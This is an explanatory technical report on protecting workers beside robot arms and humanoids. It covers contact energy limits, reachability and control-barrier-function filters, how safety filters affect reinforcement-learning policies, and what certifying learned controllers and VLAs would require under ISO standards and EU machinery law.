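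The permitted energy depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the body part can be trapped. The table gives the limits for a hand. The speeds are for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, which is the effective mass of the team's robot at one contact point.

| Shape of the tool | Energy, hand trapped (J) | Speed (m/s) | Energy, hand free (J) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
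| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.42 |

An arm holding a sharp-edged bracket could therefore pass a free hand about four times as fast as one it might trap. But the free-hand limits allow a wedge four times as much energy as a blunt surface, which makes little physical sense. The blunt limits come from the draft of ISO 10218, and the sharp ones from experiments on skin damage. A filter will enforce whatever limits the integrator enters, so she should check that they are all meant to prevent the same kind of harm.

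To measure the gain in speed, the team recorded six people doing five tasks near a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have travelled along its path under each protective method.

| Method | Share of the unprotected arm's progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone enters a fixed zone | 6.8 |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 |
| Reachability filter that stops before contact | 59.2 |
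| Energy filter that treats every contact as trapping | 82.3 |
| Energy filter that separates trapped from free contacts | 92.6 |

The people in the recordings had no moving arm to react to, but a test with a real arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for the full energy filter and 55.9% for the filter that stops before contact. The team also staged 100 trapping collisions with a force-measuring device, and none exceeded the limits. Because the team had entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, these collisions tested the filter's control of the arm but not its ability to locate a person.

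A language model can also direct a robot through such a filter. In Thumm, Agia and colleagues' *Text2Interaction* (2024), a user tells the robot how she wants it to behave. The language model plans the steps and chooses one of three modes for a provably safe controller: stop before contact, touch at low speed, or give way when pushed. Of 18 people who tried it on a real robot, 94% preferred it to an earlier system. But the choice of mode can affect safety. If the language model chose a contact mode while the gripper held a knife, the robot could stay within that mode's limits and still cut someone. An integrator should therefore restrict which modes the model can choose for each tool.

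### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) limits each command without calculating whole regions of space. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero. If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, h never drops below h₀e^(−αt), which stays above zero.

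Suppose the arm moves straight towards a stationary worker at speed v and is a distance d away. If it can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. To keep the arm at least a distance C from her, the designer can choose

h = d − v²/2a − C

If the arm accelerates towards her at a rate u, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

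The table shows the result for an arm moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, with C at 0.25 metres and α at 2 per second.

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.75 |
| 0.45 | 0 | −2.5 |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared when the arm is a metre away, the filter reduces it to 0.25, the nearest permitted value. As the arm gets closer, it has to brake, gently at first and eventually as hard as it can. A larger α lets it brake later.

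Now suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. When she is a metre away, the condition requires the arm to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared, which is more than it can do. The filter has no permitted command left, because this choice of h does not account for the worker's movement.

### A barrier function for separation distance

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, included the person's movement in the barrier function h. Their controller predicts the smallest gap between the arm and the person if the arm began to stop immediately, then subtracts a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and updates the prediction 500 times a second.

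A person's acceleration considerably affects how far they move, even while a robot makes a short stop. With the team's settings, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.35 seconds to react and brake. A person walking at a constant 1.6 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in that time. If they slow down at 3 metres per second squared, they cover 38 centimetres, and if they speed up at that rate, they cover 74. A standard speed and separation monitoring (SSM) module would use 56 centimetres in all three cases.

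Acceleration is also hard to measure with a camera. At 30 frames per second, position errors of one millimetre can change the calculated acceleration by up to 3.6 metres per second squared. Smoothing the data reduces this error but adds delay.

The team compared two ways of using the barrier function with a standard SSM module on a UR10e. Method I follows the commanded motion as closely as the barrier allows and lets the arm swerve away from the person. Method II can also slow the arm along its planned path and limits how far each joint may stray from that path. In simulation, each controller ran for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements.

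| Measure | Method I | Method II | Standard SSM module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 994 | 789 | 41 |
| Target points reached (%) | 62.9 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Average share of normal speed | Not applicable | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Average deviation from the path (mm) | 38 | 14 | None allowed |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its target points. In the bracket cell, an arm that misses a target point could fail to pick up a bracket, and one that swerves could hit the tray. Method II looks like the better compromise. The comparison with the SSM module is less clear because, if laps rise in proportion to speed, the module should have completed about 146 laps at 15% of normal speed instead of 41.

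The UR10e followed a fixed pick-and-place path, not a learned policy. Method I would be easier to combine with a learned policy because it can accept any acceleration command, whereas Method II slows the robot along a planned path and so needs one.

In tests on the real robot, h sometimes fell below zero when a person approached quickly. At some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person because it couldn't reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest increasing the minimum gap, but they still conclude that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. Their results don't support a guarantee that broad, because the barrier condition protects a person only while the arm can physically meet it.

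### How a filter changes what the policy learns

When the filter replaces an action, the training algorithm should learn from the action the robot carried out. Otherwise, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it attributes the results of the replacement action to the one the policy proposed.

An integrator can train the policy without the filter and add it afterwards. This is simple, but the policy may then keep proposing unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which a policy that took no account of its filter kept triggering it, so the robot moved back and forth.

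Training with the filter makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on it. The bracket arm could learn to rush at the worker's shoulder on every trip because the filter has always stopped it in time. She would be physically safe but probably frightened, and every stop would delay the work.

One remedy is to penalise the policy each time it triggers the filter. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) reports a test of this on a simulated mobile robot. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the filter intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid triggering the filter above all else, and its performance fell sharply. In the bracket cell, such a policy might freeze whenever the worker was near.

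The team had more success checking the whole proposed action in advance. If the action might lead to a stop, their software replaced it with a randomly chosen safe action or moved its target to a nearby safe point. In a simulated task with an arm and a person, the original filter intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and up to 7.5% early in training. Both changes cut the 2.5% rate to around 0.25% with little or no loss of performance. At five steps a second, interventions fell from one every 8 seconds to one every 80 seconds.

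Policies can also learn to work with a filter without a separate penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily early in training, but less as the policy improved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter during training and after deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections.

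Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not limit how well a policy can eventually perform, contrary to what many researchers have believed. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The best policy trained with such a filter earns as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the bounds. A filter that can only brake along the planned path is stricter, because it also blocks movements that the arm could have made safe by swerving.

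They tested the idea on two driving tasks with a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a stop. It had no violations in any training run, and the resulting policies scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of what was safe, had fewer violations than the unfiltered policies but did not eliminate them. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own learned filter, which only approximates the ideal filter in its proof.

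*CBF-RL* (2025) uses a filter and a safety reward during training so that a robot can later run without the filter. The method helped a robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs. Removing the filter would be a mistake for an arm beside a worker, because training the arm to avoid her does not guarantee that it always will.

### What the guarantees assume

A proof of safety covers the filter's model of the cell, and the real cell may differ from it.

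| Assumption | In the tests | How it could fail in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays below a top speed | 2 m/s in Thumm and Althoff's filter, 1.6 m/s in the energy filter | The worker lunges for a falling bracket |
| Sensors locate the person within a known error and delay | Simulated positions or a motion-tracking system | A stack of trays hides her hand |
| The arm brakes as the model predicts | Known joint limits and a bounded tracking error | A heavier bracket lengthens the stop |
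| The filter knows every surface that could trap someone | A fixed model of the surroundings | Somebody leaves a toolbox on the bench |
| The computer finishes each check in time | About 0.4 to 0.5 ms for the reachability filters | Another program slows the processor |

If the computer runs too slowly, the arm in Thumm and Althoff's design can fall back on a stop that the filter has already verified, provided that the hardware carrying out the stop still works. The UR10e controller instead repeats its previous command if it can't finish a calculation within 2 milliseconds. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour. A single repeat is too short to matter much, but if the computer froze, a separate device would have to stop the arm.

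Sensor errors are worse, because every check passes if the camera misses the worker's hand.

The energy filter assumes a top speed of 1.6 metres per second for every part of the body, but the standard speed for a reaching hand is 2.0. Over a 0.35-second stop, the hand could move 14 centimetres further than the filter allows for. The filter also assumes that the person doesn't move into a painful contact. In the example of the sharp-edged tool, a free hand moving towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second would raise the contact energy to about 1.1 joules, nearly three times the limit.

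### Predicting people with a known error rate

Worst-case assumptions require a wide margin around a person, such as 60 centimetres for a hand after 0.3 seconds. Some researchers therefore predict where the person will go and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how much margin to add.

Suppose an integrator records the errors in 199 predictions of the worker's hand position. If the 190th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger. The filter could then use a margin of 12 centimetres instead of 60. The method works with any predictor, but the recorded and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference.

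Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, explains that this condition fails beside a moving robot because the robot's movement changes what the person does next, so the new cases no longer resemble the recorded ones. The 95% also applies to only one prediction at a time. Adding up the 5% chance of a miss over 20 predictions gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance of at least one miss, so the method gives no guarantee for the whole sequence.

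Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the margin as errors come in, and they don't need exchangeability. Yu describes work by Zhou and colleagues that feeds such margins into a CBF. But these methods guarantee only an average success rate over a long period, and they widen the margin after a miss, when the robot may already have hit someone. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to slowing the arm early than to deciding when it must stop.

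### When the worker adapts to the robot

Yu argues that human adaptation can undermine several protections at once. A worker who gets used to the bracket arm may reach in sooner and stand closer. Demonstrations recorded before her behavior changed would then be out of date, and so would the errors used to set a conformal margin. If a policy trained on those demonstrations runs behind a filter with that margin, both could become unreliable at about the same time, so the second protection would reduce the risk less than an integrator might expect. Yu notes that nobody seems to have tested this, and suggests tracking the errors of both the policy and the filter while a user adapts.

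The survey also distinguishes barrier filters, which it says are already in use, from learned policies with certified stability, which it says are not. A typical stability proof shows that the robot's tracking error eventually stays below some bound. To calculate that bound, engineers need an upper limit on the disturbance a person can cause, which is hard to estimate from data when the person keeps adapting. Even with a small tracking error, the arm can still reach the worker if its planned path leads to her hand. A barrier filter can instead check each command as it arrives.

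A fixed safety margin can absorb changes in a worker's behaviour if it is calculated from a sound limit on her speed. Thumm and Althoff's worst-case filter doesn't predict what she will do, so it doesn't matter whether her habits have changed since the policy was trained. At 2 metres per second, her hand can still cover only 40 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Yu's claim that a fixed margin can't absorb a changing human partner is true of a margin fitted to her past behaviour.

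A worker's adaptation to the arm can still make the other assumptions false. A confident worker may lean over the arm and hide her hand from the camera, or push the arm aside because it has never hurt her. The UR10e controller is also more vulnerable than a pure worst-case filter because it relies on her current acceleration, which she can change while the arm is stopping. The safest arrangement uses learned predictions to slow the arm early and leaves the final decision to stop to a filter that assumes she could move in any direction at top speed.

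## Judging whether a learned controller can be certified

An assessor can rely on tests to approve the bracket cell because its program repeats the same movements. If a learned policy controls the arm, the tests cover only the movements it made during testing, and it may make different ones in use. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. Tests cover even less of what a VLA might do, because a worker can change its task with one sentence.

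### Where the usual checks fail

The table lists what an assessor would normally check in the bracket cell and what changes with a learned controller.

| Item to check | With a written program | With a learned policy or VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The integrator's documents define it | A new instruction or an unusual scene can change it |
| Path | The arm repeats it | The arm may take a path nobody has tested |
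| Contact points | The integrator finds the worst ones and measures the force there | Any point within reach may become one |
| Tool and workpiece | The risk assessment covers each one | The arm may pick up something nobody has assessed |
| Version | An engineer can see which movements have changed | Retraining may change any movement |
| Failure rate | Engineers calculate it from data on the parts | Data on the parts do not cover a wrong decision by the network |

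Measuring untested paths takes a long time. If a policy can move the gripper anywhere in a cubic metre, testing every 10 centimetres would mean 1,000 points. At the 52 minutes per point that Kirschner and colleagues needed, that would take about 870 hours for one body part, one direction of movement and one object in the gripper.

The integrator can avoid most of this work by limiting the arm everywhere to the speed that is safe at the worst point, but this slows the arm where it could safely move faster. If force rises in proportion to speed, the 280-newton limit allows the UR10e that Svarny and colleagues mapped to move at about 0.19 metres per second at a point near the base and 0.40 at one further out. A written program can keep the arm in the far region and use the higher speed. With a learned policy, the integrator has to use the lower speed throughout or add a safety function that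 keeps the arm out of the near region.

Retraining a learned controller can invalidate earlier test results. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), Kim, Nguyen and colleagues taught a robot to position a soldering iron from 36 demonstrations, then retrained it after recording 14 corrections from situations where it had failed at work. The retraining could have changed movements that an assessor had already measured. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) argues that machine learning will increasingly require safeguards that evolve with the robot. A simpler rule is to treat every retrained version as new, unless the safety of the cell doesn't depend on the policy.

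A learned controller can also fail while all its hardware works. When Kim and colleagues ran their robot in a factory, two of 324 cable insertions failed because a vibrating cable briefly looked fully inserted and the network signalled success too early. No sensor or motor had broken, so nobody could have predicted the error from reliability data for the parts. These failures only spoiled a solder joint, but a network that detects people could make the same kind of mistake.

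### How much testing performance level d would take

One way to establish a failure rate without understanding the network is to run it for a long time and count dangerous failures. If they occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a failure-free test has to last until that probability falls to 5%:

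T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours, so the test would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years of continuous running. A manufacturer could split the hours among many cells. The last column assumes 1,000 cells, each running 4,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 cells |
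|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 weeks |
| c | 3 in a million | 1 million | 3 months |
| d | 1 in a million | 3 million | 9 months |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7.5 years |

A single dangerous failure would raise the total for level d to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also count only if the tasks, tools, lighting and kinds of people in the tests match those in real use. If the manufacturer retrains the network every six months, the 1,000 cells never complete a nine-month test of any one version. Simulation is much faster, but it helps only if the simulated people and sensors cause the same errors as real ones.

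Engineers normally combine failure data for the sensors, relays and controllers with the layout of the circuit and its ability to detect faults, rather than waiting for failures. They also follow a controlled process for writing the software. This method suits neural networks poorly because many of their errors come from differences between the training data and the robot's work cell. Duplication, which protects against a random fault in one relay, does little here because a second copy of the same network would make the same errors, such as failing to recognise a worker.

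How much of this matters depends on what the cell relies on the network to do.

### Learned motion under a conventional safety function

The easiest design to certify lets a policy move the arm while a conventional safety function enforces the bounds. In the bracket cell, a safety-rated scanner could stop the arm when the worker comes too close, or a safety-rated speed limit could keep any contact within the force limits. The policy needs no performance level, because the assessor assumes it may command the worst possible movement at any moment. Retraining the policy therefore doesn't change the bounds.

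For this to work, the policy must be unable to change the limits, and the safety function must not rely on the policy's camera or computer. The integrator also has to set the limits for everything the arm can reach and hold, which usually makes the arm slower than one running a written program.

Giving the policy less to do reduces that penalty. Kim and colleagues kept a conventional task scheduler and pre-taught movements for the predictable parts of the job. They found that a single network for the whole job would have been difficult to validate in practice. Their policy for inserting cables could only shift the gripper in three directions, without turning it, and the hole positions varied by a few millimetres radially within a 60-degree sector. If a safety-rated position limit held the arm within that small area, an assessor could measure the worst contacts there in a day or two.

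Limits on force and speed don't cover every hazard. Suppose someone leaves a knife in the bracket tray and the policy picks it up. If 10 millimetres of the knife's edge, which is 0.02 millimetres wide, touches the worker's hand, the contact area is 0.002 square centimetres. A push of 5 newtons produces 2,500 newtons per square centimetre, about 13 times the pressure limit for the back of the hand. That force is less than 4% of the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand, so a safety function that monitors only force would not stop the arm.

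A second network could check for foreign objects. After their factory run, Kim and colleagues added a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to spot these and wrongly placed motors. Its detection rate was 98.3% over 60 trials. That is useful for production, but if a dangerous object appeared once a day, missing one in 60 would let one through about every two months. Feeding the brackets from a closed magazine, so that the gripper can't reach anything else, would be safer and probably cheaper.

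### A learned component inside the safety function

Kim and colleagues at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka also used a neural network to protect people. Their two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on an electric-motor production line, a job people had previously done by hand. In April 2026 they reported that the robot had worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and processed 108 motors. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

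A laser sensor in a corner of the workstation records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Software sorts the points into 5-centimetre cubes and labels each cube as robot, tool, obstacle or empty. Ten times a second, a neural network uses these labels and the positions of the robot's joints to predict where the arm could collide with something. The robot stops if the network marks more than 0.1% of the stop zone as occupied. If the network detects something only in the slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed.

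A conventional controller enforces the joint speed limits, and a collision detector stops the arm after contact. Kim and colleagues cite a paper on a deep-learning method for the collision detector, so an assessor should check whether this backup is also learned.

The team recorded the production of 10 motors with workers present and replayed the data to compare protective methods. The learned monitor added 9% to the production time, while a conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table added 23%. Simple distance rules had also produced many false alarms in the cluttered workspace.

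An assessor would have several objections to relying on the monitor. The network learned what obstacles look like from simulated boxes moving around the robot. The real recordings lasted less than eight minutes and contained no people, and the team labelled all of them as free of obstacles. These labels taught the network to ignore cables and tubing it had mistaken for obstacles, but they could also have taught it to ignore a hand next to a cable. The study reports the production time lost to stops but not how often the monitor missed a person.

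The monitor also has little time to react. At the standard speed of 2 metres per second, a hand moves 20 centimetres between two predictions. It crosses a slow-down zone 30 centimetres deep in 0.15 seconds, so the network makes only one or two predictions before the hand reaches the stop zone.

The backup speed limits depend on the network too. Kim and colleagues calculated that at 70% speed, the faster arm carries at most 0.295 joules, which is within the 0.49 joules allowed for a blunt blow to the hand. At full speed it would carry about 0.60 joules, which exceeds that limit. If the monitor misses the worker, the arm keeps moving at full speed, and the calculation no longer shows that contact is safe.

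At 70% speed, the arm also carries 2.7 times the 0.11 joules allowed for the face. The team considers contact with the face unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker who bends down to inspect a solder joint would bring her face to that height. Lowering the speed to 43% of normal would meet the limit without retraining the network. The soldering iron is a harder problem because the energy limits are for blunt contact, and a hot, pointed tip can burn someone even when the arm is barely moving.

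The run was also far too short to establish a failure rate. Even if the monitor made no dangerous error in 5 hours and 10 minutes, by the formula we could say with 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than 0.58 an hour. Demonstrating level d would take about 580,000 such runs without a dangerous error. Staging the approaches could make testing faster. Workers came to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes, or at least four times an hour, so to meet level d the monitor could miss no more than about one approach in 4 million. Showing that would take 12 million approaches without a miss, or almost four years of testing at one approach every 10 seconds.

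Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and say that certification would require more rigorous validation. An integrator could add a certified scanner that stops the robot whenever someone comes too close, and use the network only to slow the robot earlier. But the scanner would bring back many of the stops that the network had avoided. Most of the difference between 9% and 23% comes from relying on the network to determine when stopping is unnecessary, and nobody has yet shown that it does this reliably enough.

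### Learned behaviour with no independent limit

In some robots, a vision-language-action (VLA) model could command the motors directly, with only its training or an instruction such as "keep away from people" to prevent harm. An assessor would have no bound to verify in this design. The arm might operate safely for months, but its speed and force would still depend on the model's output for each scene.

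Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA called π0.5 and tested it on their soldering job against their own controllers, giving it 150 attempts of up to 20 seconds at each task. It succeeded less often than their controllers, particularly at inserting cables. When they tried to direct it to a hole for which it had no demonstrations, changing the written instruction made no difference. They had expected this because of how they trained it, and a model trained on more varied instructions might respond better. But the result shows why an assessor shouldn't accept an instruction in the prompt as a protective measure.

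That comparison measured whether the robot finished its task, but not how hard it touched anything or how close it came to a person. An assessor would need a test with several measurements, because each one leaves something out.

| Measurement | What it could show | What it would leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the robot does its job | A blow to the worker on the way |
| Peak contact force | Whether contact stays within the force limit | A knife or hot tip that does harm well within that limit |
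| Smallest distance | How close the arm came | Whether it could still have stopped in time |
| Refusal of harmful instructions | Whether the model recognises an obvious danger | An accident during a harmless task |

Even a test that combined force, pressure, distance and speed, and varied the objects and instructions, would sample only a few of the situations a VLA can meet. A robot that carried knives safely in 1,000 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. If it carried a knife ten times a day, it could fail about once a month at that rate.

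The design is easier to defend when the robot is too weak to do much damage, such as a Class I robot with a maximum force of 50 newtons. The network can't make the robot's motors exceed that limit. But 50 newtons is ten times the force in the knife example, so the integrator would still have to control what the robot can hold.

### What the standards and European law require

ISO 10218:2025 probably has no separate test for learned control, since the additions that Manufacturing AUTOMATION describes apply however the robot chooses its movements. The rule that an assessor must judge the whole application covers a VLA in principle, but the assessor can't follow it if nobody can list the tasks and objects the application includes.

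ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. An assessor can use it to organise the evidence, but a technical report contains guidance rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a cell against it.

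European law is more specific about learned safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. One of its lists of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party, not just the manufacturer, must assess everything on this list. For machinery with such systems built in, only the systems themselves need this assessment.

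The list covers only systems that ensure safety functions. It could include a network that decides when to stop the arm, but it would not include a policy that moves brackets while a conventional scanner provides the safety function.

Lawyers and engineers may disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and its behaviour is still hard to predict. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need third-party assessment. The European Union's regulation somewhat supports a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, when they put a product on the market, from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that "self-evolving" refers to changes after that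 point. A manufacturer with a fixed network should settle this with an assessment body before relying on the narrower reading.

In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act so that its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an exemption and says the European Commission will instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale, and apply by 2 August 2028.

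EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change, in force since 27 July 2026, should spare manufacturers from assessing the same component under two laws. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but the regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery has no equivalent binding rules on AI until the Commission acts, and that voluntary standards can't replace them. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network caused the failure.

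The concern about missing rules is justified, but the two-year gap would probably exist even if machinery had stayed in the AI Act, because the European Union's amendment also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. It matters more whether the Commission meets the deadline and keeps the requirements for records and testing. An integrator who installs a learned monitor in 2027 can ask the supplier for records and testing in the purchase contract.

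### Humanoids and the missing safe stop

The safety functions described so far end with the arm standing still. That works for an arm bolted to a bench, as long as it isn't trapping anyone or holding a load it could drop. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if a protective stop cuts its power.

David Brandt warns in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power failure, a defect or a software error can each cause a fall, which is a physical hazard when the robot weighs over 30 kilograms. By a simple calculation, a 30-kilogram robot 1.5 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly, would release about 220 joules if it toppled like a pole, and its head would hit the floor at about 6.6 metres per second. A person in the way wouldn't absorb all of that energy, but the limit that Kim and colleagues used for a blow to the chest was only 1.6 joules.

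Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose fixed arms compete with humanoids, so his firm benefits if customers share his doubts. But Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, also sees a problem with existing safety rules. In Foley Hoag's *Conversations With The Industry* (2026), he says that traditional rules assumed fixed, caged machines, and that the limits of the "big red button" become clear once robots move around with less supervision.

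A humanoid has a few alternatives to cutting the power, each with its own drawback.

| Response to danger | What it requires | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still with the power on | A balance controller that keeps working | A fault in that controller can still cause a fall |
| Kneel or sit down | Time, power and clear floor | The robot may come down on someone's foot |
| Keep people out of falling range | At least 1.5 metres of clear floor around a robot 1.5 metres tall | The robot can't work beside anyone |

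If protecting people depends on the robot staying upright, its balance controller becomes part of a safety function. If that controller is a learned policy, the assessor faces the same difficulty as with the learned monitor in the motor factory. Brandt says the requirement could be as high as level e, depending on where the robot works. Demonstrating level e from statistics alone would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

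Brandt also points out that a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If a robot needs 30 joints to stay upright and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. Designers can reduce this with backup power and joints that can compensate for one another, but each addition needs testing too.

Existing standards offer little help. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without active control. According to BSI's notice for a new standard, this gap arose because ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

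The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project received approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. The committee aims to publish the standard around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, calls that a fast schedule. She says the industry struggled to agree on what counts as a humanoid, since these robots vary in their number of arms and legs and some have wheels. The committee therefore chose to cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall over when it loses power, including four-legged ones.

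That choice makes sense because the danger of a fall depends on a robot's balance, not on how much it resembles a person. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, so its requirements may still change. DIN records that work on a European version began in January 2026.

Some humanoids will remain outside the standard. ISO's description limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. The standard may therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely while it collects training data, even though such a robot could fall on someone just as easily.

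Part 1 also covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating the robot into an application, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby. Until Part 2 is published, an integrator who wants a humanoid to hand over brackets has to build the safety case from a general risk assessment. She would be wise to keep the worker out of falling range whenever the robot is on its feet, and to have it hand over parts only while seated or supported.

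## Checking accident records after installation

An assessor approves the bracket cell as it is on the day of the tests. Later, a supervisor may raise the arm's speed to finish an order, or a technician may fit a longer gripper. Somebody has to decide when to repeat the tests, and notice when protection has weakened without a deliberate change. Accident records should help by showing which protections fail in use, but they contain very little about robots that share space with people.

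### Changes that call for new tests

Safety staff must keep ensuring that robots add no hazards as workplace applications change, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from the CDC, the US public health agency. In practice, a change calls for new tests if it could alter a value that the approval relied on.

| Change | What it can alter | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Contact area, effective mass, gaps that can trap a finger | Force and pressure wherever the tool can touch someone |
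| Workpiece | Sharpness, weight, braking time | Pressure, stopping distance, the risk assessment |
| Path or speed | Where contact can happen and how hard it is | Force at the worst points, separation distance |
| Layout | Surfaces that can trap someone, what the scanner can see | Trapping points, scanner coverage |
| Software | Reaction time, braking, safety settings | Stopping time and every safety function the update affects |

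A small increase in speed can push the contact force over the limit. Suppose the gripper pressed on a trapped hand with a peak of 240 newtons at 250 millimetres per second. Force rises roughly in proportion to speed, so at 300 millimetres per second the peak would be about 288 newtons, above the 280-newton limit. Few people would notice the extra 50 millimetres per second by watching the arm.

Force tests take nearly an hour per contact point, so few integrators will want to repeat them all after every change. They can reduce the work by recording which tests depend on which parts of the cell. A heavier bracket would mean repeating the stopping-time test and every force test done with the old bracket in the gripper, but a new lamp over the bench would probably affect only a camera.

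Software is harder to track because the supplier may change it remotely. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes suppliers that place a robot at a customer's site, then monitor and update it remotely. US courts have become more willing to apply product liability law to such software, which can make a supplier liable without proof of fault. European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that explicitly extends strict liability to software and AI. Suppliers therefore have a financial reason to document each version, but the factory should still test the arm's stopping time before the updated arm works beside people.

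### Signs of drift

A rise in protective stops is often the easiest sign to spot. Suppose the bracket cell normally has 40 stops in a shift. If the stops are independent of one another, the count would usually fall between about 27 and 53. A shift with 60 is a reason to look for a cause, such as a dirty scanner lens or a worker who has started standing closer. A sudden drop to five is more worrying, because someone may have bypassed the scanner or shrunk its field.

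Frequent stops also give people a motive to bypass a sensor. In *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Posch (2026) connects deaths in 1981 and 1984 with workers getting around safeguards. In the 1984 case, a worker in the United States entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting off the power. *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a federal report on the death, judged that the cell's barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. Neither the worker nor his colleagues seem to have recognised that the back of the robot could crush someone against a fixed pole.

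A safeguard can also work as designed and still fail to protect someone. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises an OSHA case from February 2019. A worker who was troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm then struck the worker, rupturing their intestines. This kind of interlock normally stops the machine when the door opens, but a closed door doesn't mean the machine is empty.

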